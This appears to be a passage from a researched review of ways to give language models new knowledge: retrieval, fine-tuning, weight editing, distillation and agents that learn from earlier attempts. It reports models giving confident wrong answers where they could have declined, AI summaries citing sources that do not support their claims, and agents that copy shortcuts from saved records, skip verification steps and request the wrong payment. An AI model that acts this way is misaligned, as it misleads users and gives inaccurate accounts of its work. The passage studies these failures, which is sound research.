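Suppose the shop's search finds a page stating that franchise branches set their own refund periods, but not the page that lists those periods. The retrieved page is current and relevant but doesn't answer the customer's question. The chatbot should search again or tell the customer that it couldn't find the answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this condition. A context is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer needn't be true, so last year's returns page is sufficient for a question about refunds even though it is wrong. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can do it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched those of human labellers on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

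The researchers used this judge to separate two kinds of error. On Musique, a set of questions that each need several facts, 55.4 per cent of the contexts were insufficient. Lengthening the contexts from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens hardly changed the proportion on any of the three question sets they used. Retrieval also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieved text and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 per cent to 18.6 per cent. Some of this change was an improvement, because the models also gave more right answers with retrieval. But when the context was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

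A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would also lose correct answers, because the models got 35 to 62 per cent of those questions right. Some had yes-or-no answers, and for others the model could fill the gap from its weights. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judge's rating of whether the context was sufficient with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system decline to answer below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system did answer, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10 per cent. Fine-tuning on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well, and the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

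Those were 2024 models, but the EBU and BBC found assistants no more likely to decline a year later, when they refused 17 of 3,113 questions. Changing the prompt can help. Walters and colleagues usually required a final line with a verdict, and "cannot verify" was one of the options. In a separate check, requiring this line reduced the rate at which Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

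### What better search can fix

Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, measured missed pages and distracting text separately. They wrote 436 questions about combustion science from passages in research papers, and tested several models in four conditions:

- 23.4 per cent correct with no retrieved text
- 21.1 per cent with text on the subject that didn't contain the answer
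- 58.2 per cent with the five passages that an embedding search ranked highest
- 87.3 per cent with only the passage behind the question

The search found the right passage for 43.7 per cent of the questions. The models answered about 70 per cent of those correctly, and about 50 per cent of the rest, presumably because other passages covered some of the same ground. The two groups account for the overall score:

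0.437 × 70 + 0.563 × 50 ≈ 59

If the search had always found the right passage and the models had kept scoring 70 per cent, accuracy would have risen by about 12 points. The other 17 points, from 70 to 87, seem to have been lost because the models read the right passage alongside four others. A search that returned less irrelevant text could recover them, and so could a model better at ignoring it.

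The split is rough, because questions that are easy to search for may also be easy to answer. The gap between 23 and 87 per cent is also partly due to selection, since Yang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5 got wrong without the source and right with it.

In another experiment, Walters and colleagues asked models to check outdated claims about which club a sports player belonged to. The models first got a list of search results, and then got the player's Wikipedia page in the prompt, so they didn't need to search. gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 claims when given the list, all without opening a page, and none when given the page. The count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for the small qwen3-8b.

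The right page was in the search results every time, so a better search engine wouldn't have helped gemma-4-31b. It failed because it didn't open any of the results, and whether it opens them depends on its weights. Engineers can work around this without training by having the software open the top results and paste them into the context. That wouldn't fix about half of qwen3-8b's errors, which occurred with the evidence already in its context.

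### When the text and the weights disagree

Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models to see how a model can be given the right page and still give the old answer. One of their questions concerned the footballer Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. They used the *logit lens* and a newer method of the same kind. The logit lens converts a model's activations at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if the model had to answer at that layer.

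When qwen3-8b answered correctly, the new club took the lead in the upper layers and kept it. When it failed, the new club still took the lead, but the old one overtook it in the last few layers. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b the old club led throughout. So in qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the page changed the calculation, but not enough to change the answer. But the prompt also contained a line naming the old club, so the old answer didn't come from the weights alone. The researchers only observed the layers and didn't alter any activations to test what caused the reversal.

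Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, propose a cause. An attention layer divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in the context, so a retrieved passage gets the share

S_K / (S_K + S_X)

where S_K is the total strength of the layer's links to the passage and S_X is the total for the rest of the prompt. If S_K is 2 and S_X is 6, the passage gets a quarter of the attention. On this account, strong associations learned in pretraining raise S_X and leave less for the new text.

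Researchers tested five small models on science and medical questions, each paired with a passage rewritten to support a wrong answer. The models gave that wrong answer between 19 and 61 per cent of the time. The researchers had compressed each passage to 64 tokens, which may have made it less persuasive. They also report that larger models followed the passages less often, but on the science questions the rates were nearly the same for the three Qwen models, at 20.0, 19.4 and 19.1 per cent for those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

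A low score here isn't obviously bad, since most users would want a model to reject a false statement about basic science. But the same behavior becomes a fault when the shop changes its refund period, because "14 days" contradicts the weights just as a false page would. The model can't tell an update from an error by the sentence alone, so it has to rely on other signs, such as the date and who published the page.

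Models also often make the opposite error, following the retrieved text when their weights are right. In HoH, outdated passages led models to give confident wrong answers to questions on which they more often expressed uncertainty when given no relevant text. In the experiment on changing facts described earlier, plain RAG made the model miss questions about the past that it could answer without retrieval.

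Yu and colleagues tried to make models follow the retrieved text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. They left the original weights frozen and trained an adapter of 3 to 7 million weights that gives retrieved passages a separate share of attention. Qwen3-14B then followed the rewritten passages about 84 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent on the science questions and 48 per cent on the medical ones. But its accuracy on ordinary news questions fell from 96.6 to 88.4 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B became less likely to follow the medical passages. An adapter like this changes how much a model relies on retrieved text, including any false text that someone has planted, but it doesn't teach the model any facts.

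### What a citation guarantees

Many assistants attach links to their answers so that readers can check them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) distinguishes three tests: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right subject, and whether the page supports the claim. A reader who only glances at the link can check the first two at most.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) applied the third test to the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, collected 1,609 summaries written in response to difficult factual questions. About 91 per cent gave the right answer, but only 39 per cent were both right and fully supported by the passages they cited. On 158 questions that Oumi had also asked a few months earlier, when an older Gemini model wrote the summaries, wrong answers fell from 11 to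 6 per cent, while right answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 per cent.

Oumi's strict standard failed a summary for a single unsupported aside. Oumi also checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, and the model may have used other parts of the same pages. AI models graded the summaries, and people checked a small sample. Even so, the accuracy of answers and their support from cited sources can move in opposite directions.

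The sources may be weak. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common among the 5,380 sources that Google cited, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. More citations can also make an answer seem more credible, whether or not they support it, according to earlier research cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026).

Opening the cited link is still worthwhile. Walters and colleagues asked models for sources and looked at the citations attached to the answer itself. The cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and 6 of 694 current ones, so a reader who followed the link would have caught most of the outdated answers. Following the link would not have exposed the error in the PayPal answer, because Luna attributed it to an old article on the company's own website.

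## How new knowledge is written into weights

If the clothing shop wants its chatbot to give the 14-day refund period without looking it up, the shop has to change the model's weights. Its engineers could train the model on questions and answers about returns, on the policy page, or on many rewritten versions of the page. They could also edit a few weights directly. Any of these methods can make a model repeat a new fact, but it is much harder to get the model to use the fact in other answers without losing older knowledge.

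### Training on questions and answers

Researchers call fine-tuning on questions with correct answers *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). One training step rarely changes the model's answer. In the shop example, the model starts with probabilities of 0.90 for "30" and 0.04 for "14", so the score of "30" is higher by log(0.90/0.04), or about 3.1. If each step narrows the gap by 0.3, the two scores are equal after about ten steps. Larger steps would close the gap sooner but change more of the model's other answers.

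*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested single gradient steps on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones. After one step on a new fact, Qwen3-4B got 2 per cent of the questions right, the same as without the fact, and Qwen3.8-27B went from 1 to 4 per cent. With the fact in the context, both models scored 76 per cent.

More training passes store the fact, but the model may recall it less reliably when a question differs in form from the training examples. Saka trained the larger model on 100 facts for 20 passes each, in a plain question-and-answer layout. In that layout, the model then answered all the training questions and 78 per cent of reworded ones. When the questions were formatted as chat messages, it answered 30 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the fact was in the context. The training loss covers only answers to the training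 questions, so it doesn't penalise failures on other questions.

*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An et al., 2026) adds a reinforcement learning stage after SFT. Since GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails, the method adds the correct answer to each group. With seven failed attempts and one correct answer, the average reward is 0.125 and the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875. This advantage shrinks as the model's own attempts start to succeed. The method did about as well as SFT on single facts and much better on questions that join several facts or require an inference.

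### How new facts can damage old answers

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examines how training on new facts affects a model's existing knowledge. The researchers classed a fact as unknown if PaLM 2-S, a Google model, never gave the right answer under ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

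The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on other questions peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the fraction made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6 per cent. Learning the unknown half as well lowers its score to 36.4 per cent.

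One explanation at the time was that such training teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Later work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. For example, the shop's model might start to answer "14 days" when customers ask about delivery. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early avoids most of the damage. But this works because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts, so it is little use to a shop that wants to teach them.

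### Training on documents

Continued pretraining trains a model on documents without needing questions about them, but a document may state a fact only once, and predicting its sentences is a different task from answering a question about them.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* with Wikipedia articles on events in the United States from August to November 2023. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 910 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

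| Model | Untrained | Trained on articles | Trained with ten paraphrases | Untrained, with retrieval | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Training on the articles alone helped two models slightly and made Llama 2 worse. Adding ten paraphrases of each passage helped all three, but retrieval with unchanged weights did far better. Ten paraphrases turned out to be very few, but for some years these results were good evidence against using training to add facts.

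### Why restatements help

A model trained repeatedly on one sentence can lower its loss by memorizing the exact wording. This no longer works when each example states the same fact in different words.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained Qwen3 models either on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. They then asked the models new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grader required the right conclusion, while a lenient one also accepted a statement of the relevant fact.

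After repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state the fact without drawing the conclusion. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetition from 24 steps to 192 did not consistently improve scores on questions that required using the fact. But training on 24 differently worded questions and paraphrases cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. None of these spelled out the fact's consequences, so the models hadn't simply memorised the conclusions from their training examples.

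Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, took restatement much further. For each of 200 Wikipedia passages, they prompted a language model to write seven kinds of text: key concepts, a mind map, implications, hard questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation. They repeated this until they had up to 3,200 new texts per passage, or 120 million tokens in total. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-7B on these texts and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages.

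The model scored 31.3 per cent before training. Training on five new texts per passage raised its score to 58.2 per cent, 27 texts raised it to 70.7, and the full set raised it to 91.3. The untrained model scored 91.4 per cent with the passages in its context, so training on the full set worked almost as well as supplying the passages.

Much of this gain came from the quantity of text, since 120 million tokens of plain paraphrases gave 86.9 per cent. Variety also mattered. SEAL, which trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, reached only 74.2 per cent with the same number of tokens, and its texts had become very similar. Results were weaker on long documents. On QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, 455 million tokens of new text raised another model's score from 39.3 to 57.0 per cent.

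SPA shows that training can store the contents of a small collection almost completely, but this took training text 4,000 times as long as the collection. The 200 passages contain only about 30,000 tokens, so a current model could read them all at once.

### Which facts a model can build on

Even a well-learned fact may not help a model with cases missing from its training text. Suppose the shop trains its model on the return addresses of 50 products, where all knitwear goes to one warehouse and all footwear to another. The shop wants the model to infer the address for a new jumper.

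Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this kind of inference on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation the models already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. If "crab" replaced Europe, it became the answer for both Paris and Munich. They fine-tuned each model on some of the places and asked about the others. A model that had learned the new answer for Paris could get Munich right only by using what it already knew about the two cities.

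Before the fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how *linearly readable* each relation was. They compressed the model's activations for a word such as "Paris" to 16 numbers and checked how well weighted sums of those numbers identified the continent. Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with success on the new places at between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model.

The model's ability to state the original fact was less strongly correlated with success, at 0.63 to 0.74. This fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after the researchers controlled for readability, whereas the correlation for readability was still 0.79 to 0.86 after they controlled for the ability to state the fact. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support new learning *active*, and facts that a model can recall but not build on *inert*. These correlations don't show that making a relation more readable would improve generalisation. They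 do suggest that the shop should test its trained model on new products, because a model that knows a jumper is knitwear may still get the address wrong.

### Editing a single fact

ROME, a knowledge editing method that Meng and others published in 2022, treats a weight matrix W in a feed-forward network as a store. The matrix turns a *key*, a vector that stands for a subject, into a *value*, a vector that carries what the model has learned about it. For the shop, an edit would go like this:

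1. Run the model on several texts that mention the shop's refund period, and average the vectors that reach W at that phrase. The result is the key, k.
2. Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to find a value, v, that makes the model complete the sentence with "14 days".
3. Change W so that it turns k into v.

The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

This is a rank-one matrix, like the one Dherin and colleagues derived for the effect of a context. ROME also adjusts the formula so that the edit has less effect on keys that are common in ordinary text. MEMIT, from 2023, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

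A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let W be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 2). The edited matrix is then [1 0; 2 1]. It turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), as intended, and leaves the key (0, 1) unchanged. But the key (0.6, 0.8) now gives (0.6, 2.0) instead of (0.6, 0.8), because it overlaps with k and receives 60 per cent of the edit. An edit can therefore change the answer to an unrelated question whose key overlaps with k, while missing a related question whose key does not. Over many edits, these errors can accumulate and seriously damage the model.

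### Why consequences don't follow

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes a standard set of tests for the consequences of an edit, using the musician Prince as an example. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also update its answer about the sibling's profession. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should name the new person when asked for the sibling of the label's founder. Its answer for the name of Prince's mother should stay the same.

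The question about Paisley Park doesn't contain the word "Prince", so the model first has to identify who founded the label. By then, its computation may have passed the layer that holds the edit.

Every method that changes weights also has trouble updating facts that depend on the one changed. A model trained on the shop's old gift guide learned the guide's promise of an exchange after Christmas as separate text, with no record that the promise depended on the refund period. Changing the refund period in the weights therefore does not by itself remove the promise.

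Engineers can include the consequences in the update. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) plans each edit together with a list of related facts that should change and others that shouldn't. This improves results for both kinds of facts, but can't guarantee them for facts missing from the list. The shop could also have a model read the new policy, write out what follows from it and train on the result, as Tang and colleagues did with their prompt for implications.

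### Turning a context into weights

A frozen model with the new page in its context can already work out many of these consequences. *Context distillation* uses the model's own answers as the training target. The teacher is the model with a context c, and the student is a copy without it. Training lowers

KL(π_θ(· | c, x) ‖ π_θ′(· | x))

which measures how far the student's probabilities for question x are from the teacher's. It reaches zero when the student answers as if the page were still there.

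Saka's experiments show how much the training target matters. Qwen3-8B had to sort groups of three numbers by a hidden rule. After training on a sentence that stated the rule, it could recite the sentence perfectly but sorted new groups no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Saka then had the model sort examples with the rule in its context, and trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce those judgements without the rule. With the adapter, the model scored 0.83, close to the 0.84 it got with the rule in its context.

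Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, developed this into a general method. The model reads a context, writes questions the context might help answer, and answers them with the context present. A copy of the model is then trained, without the context, to match both those answers and the original model's internal activations. Training changes only small additions to the feed-forward networks, which can be merged into the model afterwards.

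Zhang and colleagues measure the share of a context's benefit that remains after the context is removed. If the shop's chatbot answers 10 per cent of refund questions without the page, 90 per cent with it and 80 per cent after the update, the share is 70/80, or 87.5 per cent. After 50 facts were written one after another into a 14-billion-parameter model, Cortex kept 88.9 per cent of the benefit and ROME kept 28.5 per cent. With four older methods, including ROME and MEMIT, 86 to 91 per cent of responses ended in repetition or ran on until they hit a length limit. For the documentation of 15 new Python packages, Cortex kept 66 to 74 per cent of the benefit on one of the models tested. Zhang and colleagues chose contexts that clearly helped each model, so the scores leave out documents that a model can't use even when they are in its context.

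A *hypernetwork* is a network trained in advance to output weights for another network, which avoids a separate training run for each document. Doc-to-LoRA uses one to turn a document into a LoRA adapter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one model, Doc-to-LoRA kept 95 per cent of the benefit for single facts, more than Cortex did, but 24 per cent for a batch of 50 facts. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) compared fine-tuning with hypernetworks trained on a large fixed set of facts. Fine-tuning gained slightly more from larger models on familiar kinds of question, while the hypernetworks gained more on unfamiliar subjects.

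Cartridges, a 2025 method, stores a document in a form between text and weights. When a model processes a document, its attention layers compute and store vectors for every token. Cartridges trains a much smaller set of such vectors to have the same effect as the document, and software loads them in the document's place. The model's weights stay frozen, so a cartridge resembles a long soft prompt.

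### Models that edit other models

In *weight-space programming*, a leading AI model reads a smaller model's weights and writes code to change them, without using gradients. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four leading models 16 examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite or a country's capital. Each could run the small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, up to 50 times.

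The small model scored 0.3 per cent with no examples and 89.3 per cent with the 16 examples in its context. After editing, it scored between 88.5 and 93.0 per cent with no examples, depending on the editor, compared with 86.5 to 88.2 per cent after four kinds of gradient training. These averages leave out runs that the editors didn't finish. If those runs are counted, the average for Claude Opus 5.5 as editor falls to 80.5 per cent, below all four training methods. The editors also had an advantage because they already knew the tasks and could write extra examples.

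Most often, an editor measured how the examples shifted the small model's activations and wrote that shift into a few nearly unused units. These units responded to the format of the prompt, so the edits failed when the format changed. With a question-and-answer wording, accuracy after Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13 per cent, while the unedited model with examples in its context still scored 89 per cent. When Skianis and Likas showed the editor four wordings in advance, average accuracy across them rose from 32 to 78 per cent. These tasks relied largely on knowledge already in the small model, so the experiment is weak evidence about adding new facts.

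### Training while reading

A model could also update its weights as it reads, with no separate training stage. Saka had models process books in pieces of 128 tokens, take one gradient step after predicting each piece, and keep only the last 2,000 tokens or so in context. In ordinary Transformers, the loss on the rest of the book fell by 5 to 8 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B predicted the text better this way than it did with frozen weights and 32,000 tokens of the book in context.

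The updated models couldn't recall the contents of the books and documents. On RULER, a test that hides items in a long text, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87 per cent with a whole 4,000-token document in its context and 40 per cent with only the last part. After training on the whole document, it scored 38 per cent with only the last part in context. The gradient steps had adjusted the model to the document's vocabulary and style, which helps it predict the next word but not find a name from an earlier page.

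This doesn't contradict the results for Cortex, which takes many steps on questions and answers about a context instead of one step on the context's text. Saka's models also had not been trained to use such updates. TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT train a model to use them, and Saka notes that both report better retrieval after tens of billions of tokens of this training.

### Forgetting and its remedies

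*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when weights change to fit something new. O'Neill and colleagues wrote 20 invented facts into Qwen3-4B one after another. Afterwards the model answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 if it had learned each fact by repetition, and 46 per cent if it had learned from varied examples.

The result depended on how the model learned the *later* facts. In another experiment, the researchers wrote one fact into the weights, then ten more, and asked the model about the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

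| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| First fact varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Some of the forgotten knowledge remained in the model. Even when the model could no longer use a fact at all, the statement of that fact kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so newer facts seemed to be crowding out older ones. Repetition also moved the weights further than varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference.

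The model's general abilities also declined. Even with varied examples, its score on a set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. In Saka's experiments, writing 30 facts into the same model cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.5 to 48.5 per cent. About two-thirds of that drop came from answers that no longer followed the required format.

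*Replay* mixes old material into the new training, so an update that damages an old answer raises the loss. Cortex keeps only its earlier questions and has the model answer them again before each update. Across the 50 facts, it kept an average of 91.3 per cent of the benefit right after each fact's own update and 88.9 per cent at the end.

*Adapters* are easy to remove, but while loaded they can still change unrelated answers. *RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, using questions about recent news and people. The last column averages six tests of abilities the model already had.

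| Method | New facts | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT | 20.1 | 31.8 |
| LoRA adapter | 18.6 | 45.2 |
| KORE (extra examples, restricted updates) | 25.2 | 47.0 |
| Self-distillation | 20.9 | 55.1 |

O'Neill and colleagues tried keeping successive adapters from overlapping, but scores on earlier facts were 46.7 per cent with this restriction and 44.4 without it, too close to show a benefit.

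*Sparse updates* change only a few weights, in the hope of preserving the rest of the model's behaviour. Cortex did better on both new and old material when it changed only feed-forward networks, not attention layers. But changing few weights doesn't guarantee little damage. In Skianis and Likas's experiment, Gemini 4 Argon's edits lowered the small model's accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 points. Two of those edits changed only 4,478 of the model's 494 million weights.

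*Self-distillation* is context distillation on text that the student writes. The model answers a question without the reference text, and a copy that can read the reference supplies the target probabilities for each token. SFT trains a model to copy a whole reference answer, including its style and filler words, while self-distillation starts from what the model would have written anyway. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the model learned slightly more with self-distillation than with SFT, and its scores on older abilities fell by 2.1 points instead of the 25.4 lost with SFT. Their own method also gives extra weight to names, dates and other facts from the reference. With it, the model learned more than with any other method they compared, and its older abilities stayed close to their level before this training.

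Self-distillation looks worse in O'Neill and colleagues' results. After 20 facts had been added, the distilled models correctly answered 13 to 31 per cent of questions about the earlier ones, against 46 per cent for SFT on varied examples. These questions tested recently added facts, whereas Hong and colleagues tested abilities from the original training. A method that changes the model gently may protect old abilities but store new facts weakly.

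### Search inside the weights

These methods are hard to classify as either searching for a text or adapting a model. Cortex turns a context into new weights. In weight-space programming, the editor finds a change to the weights by trial and error, much as a prompt optimiser finds a prompt. The narrow test from earlier still works, because an edited or distilled model keeps its answer when the page is gone. But if the shop makes a separate adapter or cartridge for each of its 10,000 documents, software must choose which ones to load for each question, and a wrong choice has the same effect as a missed page in ordinary retrieval.

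In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) moved search into the model. They copied its feed-forward networks and trained the copies on about 170,000 news articles newer than the model's original training data, leaving the original networks unchanged. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. RING matched strong retrieval systems in accuracy and ran 3 to 19 times faster, with no outside index. The model has adapted by storing the news in its weights, but it still has to search for the right passage to write for each question. That passage then becomes part of its context, where an error can mislead the model as a bad search result would.

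A system can also keep the same facts in both its weights and a retrieval index. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared the options on questions that the original models mostly got wrong. With the facts written into their weights, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 82 per cent correctly and one with 4 billion answered 90 per cent, using prompts of 75 tokens. Retrieval from a clean index of single sentences reached 97 to 99 per cent with prompts of 90 to 827 tokens, and combining the two methods reached 98 to 99 per cent. Such an index is the easiest case for retrieval. Retrieval missed answers when the index held larger chunks or a question needed several facts, and the copy in the weights can help more in those cases.

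## Learning from experience: context and weight updates compared

An agent that repeats similar work can learn more than facts. Suppose the clothing shop's agent issues refunds through an order system that has no manual. On its first refund, the agent fails several times before finding out that the system rejects order numbers with a hyphen. The shop could save a record of that attempt and put it in the context for the next refund, or train the model on the attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts both as continual learning, which it defines as using experience and feedback to update an agent's stored state, weights or both.

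Several research groups compared the two approaches in 2026, and their results point in different directions.

### One model in four environments

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, testing Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks. The agent had to fix 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library, and complete 21 AppWorld tasks centred on a file system. It also had to make 22 temperature and melting-point measurements in ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory, and repair 44 faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment share a structure, such as the layout of the database, that an agent can discover on one task and use on the next.

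The agent received tasks one at a time. It made 16 attempts at each new task with the same weights and context, and its score was the share that succeeded. Only then could it learn from those attempts, and from one or two further rounds that didn't count toward the score. Each score therefore reflects what the agent had learned from earlier tasks. The researchers repeated every run with five different task orders.

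The software adapted the context by replaying complete records of earlier attempts and their results, up to 75,776 tokens. It kept either the best attempt from each round, even if it failed, or only successful ones. When the space ran out, it either dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones. Of the four resulting policies, the best was to keep only successes and stop adding records at the limit.

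The researchers adapted the weights by training a LoRA adapter with either GRPO or SDPO, a form of self-distillation. In SDPO, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given a successful attempt at the same task, or the feedback on a failure if no other attempt succeeded. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
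|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Best context policy and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Best context policy and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone added 20.6 points and GRPO alone added 8.2. The researchers picked the best of the four context policies after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its score, but even the worst scored 43.5 per cent.

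Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained only another 2.2 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages. But it helped in four of the five task orders, and it raised the mean under all four context policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. In two larger environments, which the researchers tested with a single task order, it added 6.4 and 4.3 points.

Some of the tasks are particularly well suited to learning from context. The 21 AppWorld tasks are seven templates with three variants each, so by the end of a run the agent has usually seen a near copy of its current task. The shop's refunds would be similarly repetitive, but a programmer's work over a year might not be.

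### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With records of past attempts in its context, the agent didn't have to rediscover its environment, and it soon almost stopped looking up AppWorld's documentation. The agent trained with GRPO alone kept looking it up about as often as the unadapted model did. The agent with records also took fewer turns, even when only successful attempts were compared.

But it also skipped steps that it still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without first running a query. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates and request a share from each. In one attempt with context alone, it requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75. The wrong amount is a quarter of $125, so it may have come from an earlier variant of the task with a different bill. An agent that had also trained with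 GRPO calculated the right share, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 of its attempts at this task, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

Adding GRPO kept the number of lookups low and restored some of the checks. On the database tasks, the share of attempts with a trial query fell at first, then rose back towards the unadapted model's level. On xarray, the agent more often ran the same test before and after an edit. GRPO may have this effect because it scores attempts made with the records in context. If a shortcut copied from a record makes an attempt fail, the update makes that shortcut less likely.

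Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim that the extra checks caused the higher scores. Showing that would take an experiment that forces or blocks the checks. The distinction is still useful for the shop, whose agent should stop testing formats for order numbers but keep checking whether a customer has already been paid.

The researchers also tested some finished agents with either the adapter or the records removed. One agent that had used both methods solved 43.8 per cent of its xarray attempts with both in place, 32.1 per cent with only its adapter, and 23.6 per cent with only its records. On AppWorld, the adapters alone did worse than the unadapted model. These agents had already practised on the same tasks, so the figures don't measure learning that carries over to new ones. They suggest, though, that an adapter trained alongside a set of records can come to depend on those records.

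### Alternating between prompts and weights

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues combined prompt search with training in a different way. They call the model's real weights "slow weights" and the prompts "fast weights", because software can change prompts often and with little compute.

Fast-slow training works in cycles. GEPA first searches for prompts that suit the model's current weights and keeps four or eight of them. The model then gets six reinforcement learning updates, with the attempts at each problem divided equally among the prompts. With eight attempts and four prompts, for example, each prompt gets two attempts, and the update compares all eight as one group. The model can therefore learn from differences between prompts as well as from chance differences between attempts that use the same prompt. GEPA then searches for prompts again with the updated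 model.

To estimate where each method would level off, the researchers fitted a curve to its accuracy R during training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the amount of training, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. As C grows, R approaches the ceiling A. When C equals C_mid, the model has made half its eventual gain. The table gives the fitted ceilings in per cent, and the factor by which fast-slow training reduced the number of training steps needed to match the best score from reinforcement learning alone.

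| Task | Ceiling, reinforcement learning | Ceiling, fast-slow training | Times fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0 | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 | 1.4 |
| Checking claims that need several documents | 17.3 | 25.0 | 3.0 |

The ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves that extend past the end of training. The step counts include only weight updates, not the rollouts needed for the prompt search. But fast-slow training's best measured score was also higher than reinforcement learning's on all three tasks.

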